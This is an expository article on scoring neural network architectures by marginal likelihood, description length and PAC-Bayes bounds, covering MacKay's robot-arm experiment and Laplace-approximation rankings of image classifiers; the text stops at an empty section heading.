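# Choosing neural network architectures by marginal likelihood, description length and PAC-Bayes bounds

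## Three ways to score an architecture from its training data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the function's outputs match a set of examples. The architecture is the part of the network that training doesn't change: the types of layer, the number of layers (depth), the number of units in each layer (width) and the connections between units. People usually choose an architecture by training several candidates and comparing them on examples not used in training. Three scores need only the training data: the marginal likelihood from Bayesian statistics, the description length from information theory, and the PAC-Bayes bound from statistical learning theory.

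A designer cannot choose a network's size by its training error, the most obvious score. A wide network can copy a narrow one by setting its surplus weights to zero, so adding units never raises the lowest achievable training error, and in practice lowers it. *It's all in your head* (2026) quotes a 1992 passage by David MacKay, who did much to bring Bayesian model comparison to neural networks. He wrote that the more complex network nearly always learns the training examples better, but the simpler one may be the better model of the problem. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) reports that a two-layer network with more weights than training examples can represent any labelling of those examples. Beyond that size, every candidate can reach zero training error, even on random labels.

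What the designer wants is good generalisation, meaning performance on new data from the same source as the training data.

### Held-out validation, the baseline

Held-out validation measures generalisation directly by training each candidate on part of the data and counting its errors on the rest. The held-out set is a sample, so the measured error rate is noisy. If the true error rate is e and the held-out set has n examples, the standard error of the measured rate is √(e(1 − e)/n). For an error rate of 5% and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.22 percentage points, so a measured 5.0% is compatible with true rates from roughly 4.6% to 5.4%. With 1,000 examples, the standard error is 0.69 points. Testing two networks on the same examples makes the comparison somewhat less noisy, because they tend to fail on the same hard examples and that shared noise cancels. Picking the candidate with the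 lowest measured rate out of many introduces a bias, because that rate is usually below the candidate's true error rate.

Holding out data also leaves fewer examples for training, and Arbel and colleagues point out that where data are hard to obtain, there may not be enough both to train a predictor properly and to test it. Cross-validation rotates the held-out part through the data, which recovers some of the loss but multiplies the number of training runs. Each further hyperparameter also multiplies the runs. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen outside ordinary weight training, such as the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Trying five strengths of weight decay on each of twenty architectures already takes a hundred runs.

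Still, this is a hard baseline to beat. It estimates the wanted quantity directly and requires no assumption about which weights are plausible.

### The marginal likelihood

A Bayesian treats the weights w as uncertain. The prior p(w) is a probability distribution over weights before anyone has looked at the data, for networks usually a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the data D. (For a classifier, D means the labels, with the inputs taken as known.) Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result into the posterior p(w | D), the distribution over weights after seeing the data. The rescaling constant is the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, define it for a model M as

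p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w, M) p(w | M) dw.

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the training data under a network with weights drawn at random from the prior, averaged over all draws. Its definition involves no training. The architecture matters because it determines which functions random weights produce.

The same number has a second reading. By the ordinary rules of probability it factorises into a product of predictions,

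p(D | M) = p(d₁ | M) × p(d₂ | d₁, M) × p(d₃ | d₁, d₂, M) × …,

where each item is predicted from the items before it. Poor early predictions, made when the model has seen almost nothing, stay in the product for good.

The marginal likelihood penalises a flexible model even though that model contains better fits. As *Sparsity by Default* (2026) stresses, the marginal likelihood sums to one over all the data sets that might have occurred, so a model that can produce many different data sets has less probability for each. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, draws this as two curves over the possible data sets, a tall narrow one for the simple model and a low wide one for the complex model. Where both models can account for the observed data, the simple one has the higher curve.

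Lotfi and colleagues also give a rough formula for the size of the penalty. If the posterior has a single peak at ŵ, the integral is about the height of the peak times its relative width:

p(D | M) ≈ p(D | ŵ, M) × (posterior width / prior width).

The Occam factor is the ratio of a weight's posterior width to its prior width. If the prior lets a weight range over a width of 1 and the data narrow that to 0.01, the weight contributes a factor of 1/100, which lowers the log marginal likelihood by 4.6 nats (natural-log units), or 6.6 bits. A weight that remains as uncertain as before contributes a factor of 1, so it adds no penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't depend only on the number of weights, and a very large network can score higher than a small one if its prior already favours functions like the true one. By contrast, Lotfi and colleagues compare a straight line through the origin with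 a polynomial of degree 100 on data that lie on a line. Both models contain the right answer, but random coefficients in the polynomial almost never produce a line, so its marginal likelihood is far lower.

### Ten coin tosses

A coin example is small enough to work by hand. In model F, the coin is fair. In model U, the probability of heads is an unknown θ with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. The data are ten tosses in a given order, so model F assigns every possible sequence a probability of 1/1024, or 10 bits (−log₂(1/1024)).

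For a sequence with eight heads, model U gives

∫ θ⁸(1 − θ)² dθ = 1/495, or 8.95 bits.

The unknown-bias model gives a sequence with five heads a probability of 1/2772, or 11.4 bits. Fewer bits mean a higher probability, so eight heads favour the unknown bias by about two to one, and five heads favour the fair coin by about 2.7 to one. The last column below shows the fit of the single best θ, chosen after seeing the tosses.

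| Sequence | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Best θ in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 10 bits | 8.95 bits | 7.22 bits |
| 7 heads, 3 tails | 10 bits | 10.37 bits | 8.81 bits |
| 5 heads, 5 tails | 10 bits | 11.44 bits | 10 bits |

The hindsight column corresponds to training error. It never exceeds the fair coin's 10 bits, so anyone choosing by it would never have a reason to prefer the fair coin. Scoring by marginal likelihood adds between 1.4 and 1.7 bits to the hindsight figure. This addition is the Occam factor, and it is large enough to favor the fair coin at seven heads and at five.

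The factorised form gives the same answer. After h heads in m tosses, model U predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(m + 2). If the eight heads come first, their predictions multiply to 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 8/9 = 1/9. The two tails contribute factors of 1/10 and 2/11, which brings the product to 1/495. Any order of the same tosses gives this product, though the individual predictions differ.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with a million weights, so practical methods approximate it. The Laplace approximation, for example, replaces the posterior with a Gaussian around one trained solution.

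### Description length

The coin's probabilities, written in bits, are also message lengths. Suppose a sender must transmit the ten tosses to a receiver using a code they agreed on beforehand. For every probability distribution P, there is a code that spends −log₂ P(x) bits on the message x, up to rounding, so more probable messages get shorter codewords. Every usable code corresponds to a distribution in the same way. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this link between codes and probabilities the most important observation of the subject. The 8.95 bits is therefore the length of a message encoding the ten tosses, about one bit shorter than sending them literally.

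Compression of this kind is unlikely to happen by luck. Grünwald shows that, for any code fixed in advance, the chance of shortening a sequence of fair coin tosses by more than k bits is below 2^−k. For 20 bits, that is less than one in a million. Compression by a code chosen after seeing the data proves nothing, because such a code could represent that one sequence as a single "1".

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, recommends the model that gives the shortest message. Its oldest form is the two-part code. The sender first describes a hypothesis H, then describes the data with the help of H, and the total is

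L(H) + L(D | H).

L(D | H) is −log₂ p(D | H), the training loss in bits. L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. For the coin, suppose the sender and receiver agree on four possible biases, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Naming one of them takes 2 bits. With eight heads, the best choice is 0.8 and the data take another 7.22 bits, so the message is 9.22 bits long, still shorter than the fair coin's 10. With five heads, the best available bias is 0.4 or 0.6 and the total is 12.3 bits. A finer list would fit some sequences better but take more bits to index. With eleven biases from 0 to 1, the eight-heads message grows to 10.7 bits, which is longer than the fair coin's 10.

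Grünwald and Roos (2019) compare the two-part code with the Bayesian one in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*. The two-part code uses only the best hypothesis, while the marginal likelihood sums the contributions of all of them, so with the same prior the Bayesian message is never longer. A uniform mixture of the four biases encodes the eight-heads sequence in 8.70 bits, compared with 9.22 bits for the two-part code, which names one bias.

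For a neural network, H is the list of weights, together with the architecture if the receiver does not already know it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) gives a two-part code for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, in which both sides already have the inputs and only the labels need sending. L(H) is awkward because it depends on how the weights are encoded. A million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, while a less precise format takes fewer bits but fits the data worse. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis may be long under one code and short under another, so a careless choice of code makes the procedure arbitrary. One way to avoid this problem is the prequential code, which sends each label using a network trained on the labels already sent and never sends the weights.

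### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") guarantee that, with a stated probability, the true error is not far above the training error. The marginal likelihood and the description length come with no such guarantee about new data.

The bound again needs a prior p over weights, which must stay fixed before the data arrive. It also needs a second distribution q, by custom called the posterior, though it need not come from Bayes' rule. Any distribution will do, and the user may choose it after seeing the data; a common choice is a small Gaussian cloud around the trained weights. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

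KL(q ‖ p) = the average of log(q(w)/p(w)) over weights w drawn from q.

It is zero when q and p are identical and grows as q concentrates where p put little probability. In the form that Lotfi and colleagues give, David McAllester's bound of 1999 holds that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

true error ≤ training error + √( (KL(q ‖ p) + log(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) ).

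Both errors are averages over networks drawn at random from q, so the guarantee covers only the average. The network that training produced may do better or worse.

With 60,000 examples, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), log(n/δ) is 14, the fraction is 5,016/119,999, and its square root is about 0.20. If the networks drawn from q make 2% errors on the training data, their true error is at most about 22%. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, states the theorem with slightly different constants, which also lead to 0.20. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the KL term, since the penalty would be 0.012 if q equalled the prior. Because of the square root, halving the penalty requires reducing the divergence to a quarter or using four times the data. The bound is much looser than held-out validation, which measured a 5% error to within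 half a percentage point using 10,000 examples.

The bound can be much looser. Alquier considers a two-layer network with 100 hidden units for images of 100 × 100 pixels, with about a million weights that are each either −1 or +1. Under a uniform prior, singling out one network takes log 2 nats per weight, or about 693,000 nats in all. With 10,000 training images, the bound is several times larger than 1, which makes it vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. A non-vacuous bound rules out at least the performance of random guessing, which for ten equally common classes means a value below 90%.

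### The shape they share

All three scores add a measure of fit to a measure of distance from a prior. For the marginal likelihood the derivation takes two lines. Bayes' rule holds for every w, so

log p(D | M) = log p(D | w) − log( p(w | D) / p(w) ).

The left side does not depend on w. Averaging the right side over the posterior changes nothing, and the last term becomes a KL divergence:

log p(D | M) = expected fit − KL(posterior ‖ prior),

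where the expected fit is the average of log p(D | w) over the posterior. With the sign turned round, this is training loss plus distance. The coin confirms it. For eight heads the average loss under model U's posterior is 7.87 bits and the divergence is 1.08 bits, which together make 8.95. For five heads the parts are 10.63 and 0.81.

The two-part code is the case in which q puts all its weight on one hypothesis, H. The KL divergence of q from a discrete prior is then −log p(H), which is L(H), the length of the model's description. McAllester's bound also combines the training loss with the KL divergence of q from the prior, but it averages the loss per example and puts the divergence under a square root.

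*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) gives a case where the marginal likelihood and a PAC-Bayes bound agree exactly. It uses a different bound, due to Olivier Catoni, for which the best q minimises n × training loss + KL(q ‖ p). If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this q is the Bayesian posterior and the minimum is −log p(D | M), so a higher marginal likelihood means a smaller upper bound on future loss. The result requires the loss to stay between fixed limits, which the negative log-likelihood does not always do, so the paper derives further bounds for some unbounded cases.

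Outside that case, the exact form of the penalty matters. A divergence of 5,000 nats over 60,000 examples adds 0.083 nats per example to the negative log marginal likelihood, and 0.20 to McAllester's bound. Suppose a larger network has a training loss of 0.10 and a divergence of 5,000 nats, while a simpler one has a loss of 0.16 and a divergence of 2,000 nats. For simplicity, assume also that both scores use the same loss, which lies between 0 and 1. Adding KL/n gives 0.183 for the larger network and 0.193 for the simpler one. McAllester's formula reverses their ranking, giving 0.304 and 0.290.

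The marginal likelihood can be approximated by replacing the true posterior in its formula with a simpler distribution q. The result, expected fit minus KL(q ‖ p), never exceeds the true value, so practitioners maximise this evidence lower bound over a family of simple distributions. The choice of family can bias the result. Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026), in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, studied linear regression, where the exact answer is available for comparison, and chose the signal and noise strengths by maximising the bound. When q treated the weights as independent, the procedure attributed too much of the data to noise and underfitted. When q was low-rank, allowing uncertainty in only a few directions, it overfitted. These are theorems about a linear model, so they suggest that similar errors are possible in deep networks but do not show that they occur.

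### What each score measures

The three scores are related but measure different things. Marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the architecture before training, description length measures how short a message encoding the data can be, and a PAC-Bayes bound limits how large the error on future data can be.

The message length requires the fewest assumptions. Grünwald emphasises that a description length depends only on a code and a data set, and does not require a true distribution behind the data. Without further assumptions, however, it gives no guarantee about new examples. A PAC-Bayes bound does, but it assumes that old and new examples are drawn independently from the same source.

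The marginal likelihood evaluates a model as it was before training. Lotfi and colleagues consider it well suited to comparing fixed hypotheses, such as rival explanations of Mercury's orbit, but poorly suited to choosing the network that will predict best once trained. The coin example can show the difference. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.7 and seven of the ten tosses come up heads. The marginal likelihood favours the fair coin, at 10 bits to model U's 10.37. But after those tosses model U predicts heads with probability 2/3, and its expected loss on the next toss is 0.88 bits, compared with 1 bit for the fair coin. Model U's deficit comes from the first few tosses, when it had little or no data to learn from, and doesn't affect its prediction for the eleventh.

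PAC-Bayes bounds do apply to the trained network, or at least to networks drawn at random from around it, but they give only an upper limit on the true error. That limit rises slightly with the number of candidates a designer compares, if the guarantee has to cover whichever one wins. A high bound is less informative than a low one because the true error may be far below it. For example, two networks with bounds of 22% and 30% may well have true errors of 3% and 2%, respectively.

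## MacKay's robot arm: choosing the number of hidden units in 1992

Ranking neural networks by marginal likelihood goes back to a small experiment with a simulated robot arm. Stephen Gull and John Skilling had developed a method that Gull used to reconstruct images. MacKay (1992) applied it to networks in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* and called the marginal likelihood the "evidence".

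The arm has two joints, set at angles x₁ and x₂, and two segments of lengths r₁ and r₂. Its hand is at the point

y₁ = r₁ cos x₁ + r₂ cos(x₁ + x₂), y₂ = r₁ sin x₁ + r₂ sin(x₁ + x₂).

The network takes the two angles as input and outputs the two coordinates. MacKay used 200 training examples, with noise added to the coordinates, and kept another 200 for testing. Each network had one hidden layer, a row of units between the inputs and outputs, and MacKay varied the number of units in it from roughly 6 to 20. Each hidden unit adds five weights: two from the angles, two to the coordinates and a bias (a constant offset). With the two output biases, a network of h hidden units has 5h + 2 weights, which is 32 for six units and 102 for twenty. The 200 training examples supply 400 target numbers.

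### From a trained network to a score

Training minimises the regularised objective

M(w) = βE_D + αE_W,

where E_D is half the sum of squared errors on the training data and E_W is half the sum of squared weights. The constant α is the strength of weight decay. In probabilistic terms it is also the prior precision, because a Gaussian prior with variance 1/α is proportional to exp(−αE_W). Likewise, if the noise is Gaussian with variance 1/β, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−βE_D). The weights that minimise M are therefore the peak of the posterior. For N target numbers and k weights, filling in the constants of proportionality gives the evidence:

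p(D | α, β) = (β/2π)^(N/2) × (α/2π)^(k/2) × ∫ exp(−M(w)) dw.

The integral runs over all k weights and has no closed form, since the network's output is not linear in them. The Laplace approximation replaces M by a quadratic around a minimum ŵ. The slope of M is zero there, so the lowest-order correction involves second derivatives:

M(w) ≈ M(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ A (w − ŵ).

A is the Hessian of M, the matrix of its second derivatives. It is the curvature of βE_D with α added along the diagonal.

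With this substitution the integrand becomes a Gaussian bump, whose volume is easy to work out. Along a direction in which A has curvature a, the integral is √(2π/a). Multiplying over all k directions gives (2π)^(k/2) / √(det A), because the determinant of a matrix is the product of its curvatures. Taking logarithms, the factors of 2π that belong to the weights cancel, leaving

log p(D | α, β) ≈ −βE_D(ŵ) − αE_W(ŵ) − ½ log det A + (k/2) log α + (N/2) log(β/2π).

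The first term measures the fit and the second penalises large weights. The third and fourth add up to the logarithm of the Occam factor, which is −½ Σ log((λᵢ + α)/α), where λᵢ is the curvature of βE_D along direction i. A direction with λ = 99α has a posterior ten times narrower than its prior and lowers the score by 2.3 nats, while one with λ = 0.01α lowers it by 0.005 nats.

### Setting the weight decay

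The formula still contains α, which nobody knows in advance. MacKay chose the value that maximises the evidence. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero, with the λᵢ held fixed, gives

α = γ / Σ ŵᵢ², where γ = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α).

Each term of γ lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the data determine the weights along the corresponding direction and close to 0 when the prior does, so γ measures the number of well-determined parameters. Since 1/α is the variance of the prior, the formula estimates this variance in the usual way, but divides by γ instead of k. One trains the network for a while, computes γ, resets α, and repeats until both settle. A companion formula, 2βE_D = N − γ, sets the noise level.

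A toy problem in MacKay's *Hyperparameters* shows why the count must be γ. Someone measures a property of four objects, with noise of standard deviation 1, and gets 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. Every λ is 1. The formulas converge to α = 0.124, which gives γ = 4/1.124 = 3.56. The estimates shrink to about ±2.8 and ±2.5, and their squares sum to 28.6. Four more objects that nobody has measured would each have a λ of 0, so they would add nothing to γ and change neither α nor the existing estimates. Unused weights in an oversized network behave the same way.

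David Wolpert objected to estimating α. In *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*, he pointed out that one can integrate it out exactly instead. Under MacKay's flat prior on α, the exact posterior then peaks at w = 0, a network that ignores its inputs. Wolpert called this answer silly and blamed the prior. But the peak was correct under the stated assumptions, so any different answer from the evidence procedure was due entirely to approximation error.

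MacKay answered that the peak of a posterior in many dimensions can be far from nearly all of its probability mass. For a Gaussian with unit variance in 1,000 dimensions, almost all the mass lies about 31.6 units from the peak. In the example with eight objects, integrating α out and then taking the peak shrinks estimates of 2.8 to 0.04, with error bars of only 0.11. Predictions average over the posterior's mass, so for prediction MacKay had the better argument. His argument depends on the data fixing α fairly precisely. The uncertainty in log α is about √(2/γ), which is 0.2 when γ is 50 but 0.6 when γ is 5.

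Moody's generalised prediction error, a rival criterion of the time, uses the same γ. In units where the fit is βE_D, Moody's penalty is γ. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, MacKay showed that, under some assumptions about the curvatures, the evidence penalty is about ½(γ log(N/γ) + γ). With N = 400 targets and γ = 40 well-determined parameters, Moody's penalty is 40 nats and the evidence penalty is about 66, and the gap widens with more data. MacKay found Moody's criterion unreliable for over-flexible networks because its derivation assumes that the test inputs are the same as the training inputs.

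### One solution at a time

An architecture's marginal likelihood is an integral over every setting of the weights, but the Laplace approximation covers only the region around one minimum. A network has many minima. Some are copies of each other, because exchanging two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. A solution with ten hidden units therefore has 10! = 3.6 million equivalent versions. Multiplying by that number is easy, and adds 15 nats to the log marginal likelihood. Other minima, which training finds from different starting weights, represent different functions, and nobody can list them all.

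MacKay scored each trained network separately. This suited the intended use, since an engineer would run one network rather than the whole posterior and would want to know which one to keep. The score can also be used to compare two networks with the same number of hidden units, which matters when one training run has landed in a poor minimum. But it doesn't give the marginal likelihood of an architecture. If architectures are judged by their best solutions, one with a single excellent minimum and many poor ones looks as good as one in which every run succeeds.

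### A hundred solutions

MacKay trained about a hundred networks of different sizes. Training error fell as he added hidden units. The evidence rose steeply at first, because the smallest networks could not model the arm, and peaked at 10 to 12 hidden units (52 to 62 weights).

The evidence peaked at a sensible network size, which was encouraging, but it did poorly at its purpose, identifying networks that predict well. Rejecting solutions with low evidence would have discarded many with low test error.

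MacKay identified the prior as the cause. A single constant α had governed all the weights, which amounts to assuming that weights in both layers have the same typical size, and nothing about the problem supports that assumption. If someone records the hand's position in centimetres instead of metres, the weights into the output units must grow a hundredfold, while the weights from the angles to the hidden units stay the same. This change of units alters the network's probability under the prior, even though the network is the same in every respect that matters.

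To estimate the size of the effect, suppose a network has 25 well-determined weights of typical size 3 in one layer and 25 of typical size 0.3 in the other. A single shared prior would need a standard deviation of about 2.1, which is too narrow for the first group and seven times too wide for the second. Two separate priors would raise the log probability of the same 50 weights by about 40 nats. The data determine these weights under either prior, so the predictions hardly differ. Solutions whose layers differ more in scale therefore have lower evidence under a shared prior even though they predict no worse, which is the pattern MacKay saw.

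MacKay's fix used three constants: one for the weights from the inputs to the hidden units, one for the hidden units' biases, and one for the weights and biases of the outputs. The same update formula applies, with a separate γ for each group. A full comparison must also average over the constants' possible values. With 25 well-determined weights in a group, and a prior on α spread evenly over four powers of ten, this averaging lowers the log evidence by about 2.6 nats per constant, far less than the 40 nats in the example.

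The evidence rose under the new prior. MacKay described its correlation with test error as "extremely good", and as much poorer when the prior used a single decay rate. He acknowledged that the correlation was an empirical finding and that no theory yet connected the evidence to generalisation error.

### What the failure meant

MacKay regarded the first result as useful. The evidence follows from explicit assumptions by the rules of probability, so if it disagrees with test error, some assumption must be wrong and should be looked for. He listed among the advantages of the approach that it "helps detect poor underlying assumptions in learning models". He made the same point about comparing Bayesian inferences with cross-validation in the summary of his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian methods for adaptive models*.

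Wolpert thought this made the method immune to failure. MacKay had revised his model while looking at the test set, then reported the improved correlation on the same set. If he had used a separate validation set for the revision, he would have had to explain why, if validation error is a trustworthy guide, he didn't choose α and β by cross-validation and leave the evidence out. Wolpert was also unimpressed by MacKay's earlier success on a simpler interpolation problem, where the evidence selected α = 2.5 but test error was practically the same for any value within three orders of magnitude.

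Someone who keeps widening the space of priors until evidence and test error agree is fitting the priors to the test set. In the robot-arm case this danger was probably small. If evidence had no relation to test error, the correlation across a hundred independent solutions would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the best of twenty priors would reach only about 0.2. Solutions to the same problem are not fully independent, so chance could produce a somewhat higher correlation. But MacKay revised the prior only once, and both the argument about units and the rise in evidence, which is computed from the training set alone, support that revision without any test data.

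Wolpert's objection is stronger as a point about how the evidence is used in practice. MacKay concluded that evidence and generalisation correlate well for models "well matched to a problem", but in this experiment he found the mismatch by using the test set. A designer without held-out data would have seen a plausible peak at 10 to 12 units and had no warning that the evidence ranked individual networks poorly. Comparing the evidence for the two priors would have identified the better one, but the designer would first have had to think of it. The choice of prior is still a source of wrong rankings in modern networks.

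*Bayesian Backprop in Action* (Thodberg, 1993) provided some independent support from other data. It applied the framework to a spectroscopy problem, extended it to networks with some connections removed, and found that the networks with the highest evidence generalised well.

MacKay's next application was less favourable to the evidence as a way of ranking networks. In a 1993 contest to predict a building's energy use, he gave each input its own decay constant, so that irrelevant inputs would have little effect, and won by a clear margin. *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* describes how he used the evidence to optimise 28 such constants at once in each network. This answers part of Wolpert's question, because cross-validating 28 constants at five values each would mean testing more than 10¹⁹ combinations, whereas the evidence has a gradient to follow. But calculating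 the evidence of whole networks "proved problematic", and MacKay instead ranked the twenty or so candidates for each target, most with 4 to 8 hidden units, by their error on held-out validation data.

Radford Neal questioned whether the number of hidden units needed choosing. In his thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, he sampled from the posterior by simulation instead of fitting a Gaussian to one peak. He also used priors designed so that the distribution over functions converges as the network grows. Large networks then gave good results even on small data sets, and Neal concluded that there was no need to limit a network's complexity to suit the amount of data. On that view, MacKay's peak at 10 to 12 units reflects his prior and his approximation as much as the difficulty of the robot arm problem.

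### Cost and limits

One limit MacKay named is that computing the Hessian's determinant and the trace of its inverse takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of weights. For the largest robot-arm network, with 102 weights, that is about a million operations, which was no obstacle even in 1992. MacKay also computed the Hessian explicitly in the energy contest, for networks with a few hundred parameters. A network with a million weights would need about 10¹⁸ operations, and its Hessian would have 10¹² entries, so later users of the method had to find approximations to the Hessian that needed less computation and memory.

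The other limit is the accuracy of the Gaussian approximation. The posterior approaches a Gaussian as data accumulate, and the approximation breaks down when a network has many weights relative to the data. A robot-arm network with 10 hidden units has nearly eight target numbers per weight, and one with 20 has about four. The score is therefore least reliable for the largest networks, which it is supposed to rule out.

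## Ranking image classifiers by an approximate marginal likelihood

Networks soon became too large for MacKay's method, which needs a new determinant of the Hessian each time the weights change. A fully connected classifier for the MNIST handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 units, has 1.49 million weights, so its Hessian would fill about nine terabytes. If training stops short of a minimum, the exact Hessian can also have negative curvature in some directions, which makes the Gaussian integral behind the Laplace formula diverge. Most researchers in Bayesian deep learning used validation data instead.

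Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) revived the method for image classifiers in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*. They kept the Laplace formula, replaced the Hessian with matrices that take less computation, and ranked about 40 networks on each of three image datasets.

### Cheaper substitutes for the Hessian

The Hessian of the training loss has two parts. One comes from the curvature of the loss as the network's outputs change, the other from the curvature of the outputs as the weights change. The generalised Gauss–Newton approximation drops the second part. Let J hold the derivative of every output with respect to every weight, L the curvature of the loss in the outputs, and P the prior precisions along its diagonal. Then

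H ≈ JᵀLJ + P.

The dropped part scales with each example's prediction error, so the approximation is best where the network fits well. The remaining part never has negative curvature. Immer (2020), in *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks*, showed that dropping the other part amounts to replacing the network, near its trained weights, with a model that is linear in those weights.

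The empirical Fisher approximation needs only the gradient of the loss on each example. With these gradients stacked in a matrix G, it is

H ≈ GᵀG + P.

For each example, this version computes one gradient instead of one per class, which reduces the computation by a factor of roughly the number of classes. But an example's gradient shrinks with its error. In a regression with a noise variance of 1, an example whose prediction is off by 0.1 contributes only a hundredth of its Gauss–Newton curvature.

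Both matrices still have a row for every weight. A standard identity gives the same determinant from a matrix with one row per training example (empirical Fisher) or one per pair of example and class (Gauss–Newton). Using the identity helps with a few hundred examples but not with MNIST's 60,000.

The Kronecker-factored approximation ignores curvature between layers and simplifies it within each layer. The gradient for the weight from input j to unit i is the input's activity aⱼ times a backpropagated signal gᵢ, so the curvature between two weights in the layer is an average of products such as gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ. The approximation replaces this average with the average of gᵢgₖ times the average of aⱼaₗ, as if the inputs and the signals varied independently. These two sets of averages form two small matrices, and the eigenvalues of the layer's curvature matrix are all the products qᵢwⱼ of their eigenvalues.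 With the layer's prior precision p added, the determinant is the product of the terms qᵢwⱼ + p. The first layer of the MNIST network has 803,000 weights, but its determinant can be calculated from only 784 + 1,024 = 1,808 eigenvalues.

The diagonal approximation keeps only the curvature of each weight by itself. For the empirical Fisher, this means squaring each example's gradient and adding up the squares. Here are the approximate costs of one estimate for the MNIST network, from the leading terms in the paper's cost formulas with constant factors left out:

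| Approximation | What it keeps | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Full Gauss–Newton | Every pair of weights | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Full empirical Fisher | Every pair of weights | 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Diagonal Gauss–Newton | Each weight alone | 9 × 10¹¹ |
| Kronecker-factored | Pairs within a layer, factored | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Diagonal empirical Fisher | Each weight alone | 9 × 10¹⁰ |

By the same calculation, one ordinary training epoch takes about 9 × 10¹⁰ operations, so the last two forms need little more computation than an extra epoch.

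The diagonal form overstates the penalty when weights can compensate for each other. If two weights each have a curvature of 100 and the cross term is 99, the determinant is 199. The diagonal form gives 10,000, which lowers the log marginal likelihood by an extra 2 nats. Although MacKay had called diagonal approximations "no good", Immer and colleagues found that they worked well in practice, especially for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image.

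The scores depend heavily on the approximation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network trained separately with each approximation scored −0.967 nats per training image with the Kronecker-factored form and −1.359 with the diagonal empirical Fisher. The difference is about 0.39 nats per image, or about 20,000 nats over the 50,000 training images. Replacing that network with a residual network, which adds each block's input to its output, raised the Kronecker-factored score by only 0.25 nats per image. Scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same approximation.

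### Updating the prior during training

MacKay needed three decay constants to make the evidence agree with test error on the robot arm. Immer and colleagues gave each layer's weights and biases separate prior precisions, up to about 400 per network, and adjusted them during training. In their larger experiments, they estimated the marginal likelihood every five or ten epochs and then took 100 gradient steps on the prior precisions. These steps take little compute because the stored curvatures stay fixed and only the precisions added to them change.

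The Laplace formula assumes a minimum has been reached, which is not true halfway through training. The authors derived a correction for the remaining slope but left it out because it didn't help. On a small regression problem, the procedure started from three different prior precisions and each time reached the optimum that a grid search had found.

Training with the Kronecker-factored form and an update every ten epochs took about twice as long as a single run with fixed hyperparameters. Cross-validation could have been used to test two settings in the same time.

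### The ranking of about 40 networks

For the architecture study, the authors used the diagonal empirical Fisher, the form that needs the least computation. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), they trained convolutional and residual networks with first-layer widths from 4 to 64 channels and depths from 1 to 110 layers. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains grey-scale pictures of clothing, they compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones. They trained each network for 250 epochs and ranked it by its final marginal likelihood.

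The Spearman rank correlation between marginal likelihood and test accuracy was 97% on both CIFAR datasets and 69% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-100 the network with the highest score, a residual network with 10.5 million weights, also had the highest test accuracy, 74.2%. On CIFAR-10 the top-scoring network reached 93.0%, against 93.3% for the most accurate one. On Fashion-MNIST, choosing by the score would have cost 3.6 percentage points, as these four convolutional networks show:

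| Weights | Log marginal likelihood per image | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 566 | −0.417 | 85.3% |
| 2,296 | −0.341 (highest) | 89.8% |
| 25,516 | −0.344 | 92.2% |
| 1,573,356 | −0.436 | 93.4% (highest) |

The network with 566 weights scored 0.019 nats per image higher than the one with 1.57 million. Over 60,000 images the difference is 1,140 nats, so the estimate favoured the smaller network by e¹¹⁴⁰ to one, though that network made more than twice as many test errors. Immer and colleagues attribute the lower correlation on this dataset to the fact that the score tends to select much smaller networks over slightly more accurate ones.

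The wide range of accuracies among the CIFAR-10 networks, from 58% to 93%, also inflates the 97%, because it is easy to tell the worst networks from the best. Among the 14 networks with accuracies above 92%, the published scores give a rank correlation of only about 0.62. Noise in the test set accounts for some of that drop, since these 14 accuracies span only 1.2 points and, with 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 93% has a standard error of about 0.25 points. But the lower figure is the relevant one for a designer, who usually chooses among good candidates.

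The authors didn't report how well held-out accuracy would have ranked the same networks. With 5,000 held-out images, the standard error of each accuracy would have been at most about 0.7 points. The accuracies spanned 35 points, so held-out accuracy would probably have ranked the networks nearly as well as the marginal likelihood did, or better. The advantages of the marginal likelihood here are that it needs no held-out data and sets many hyperparameters in a single run.

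### Cross-validation and the trouble with rescaling

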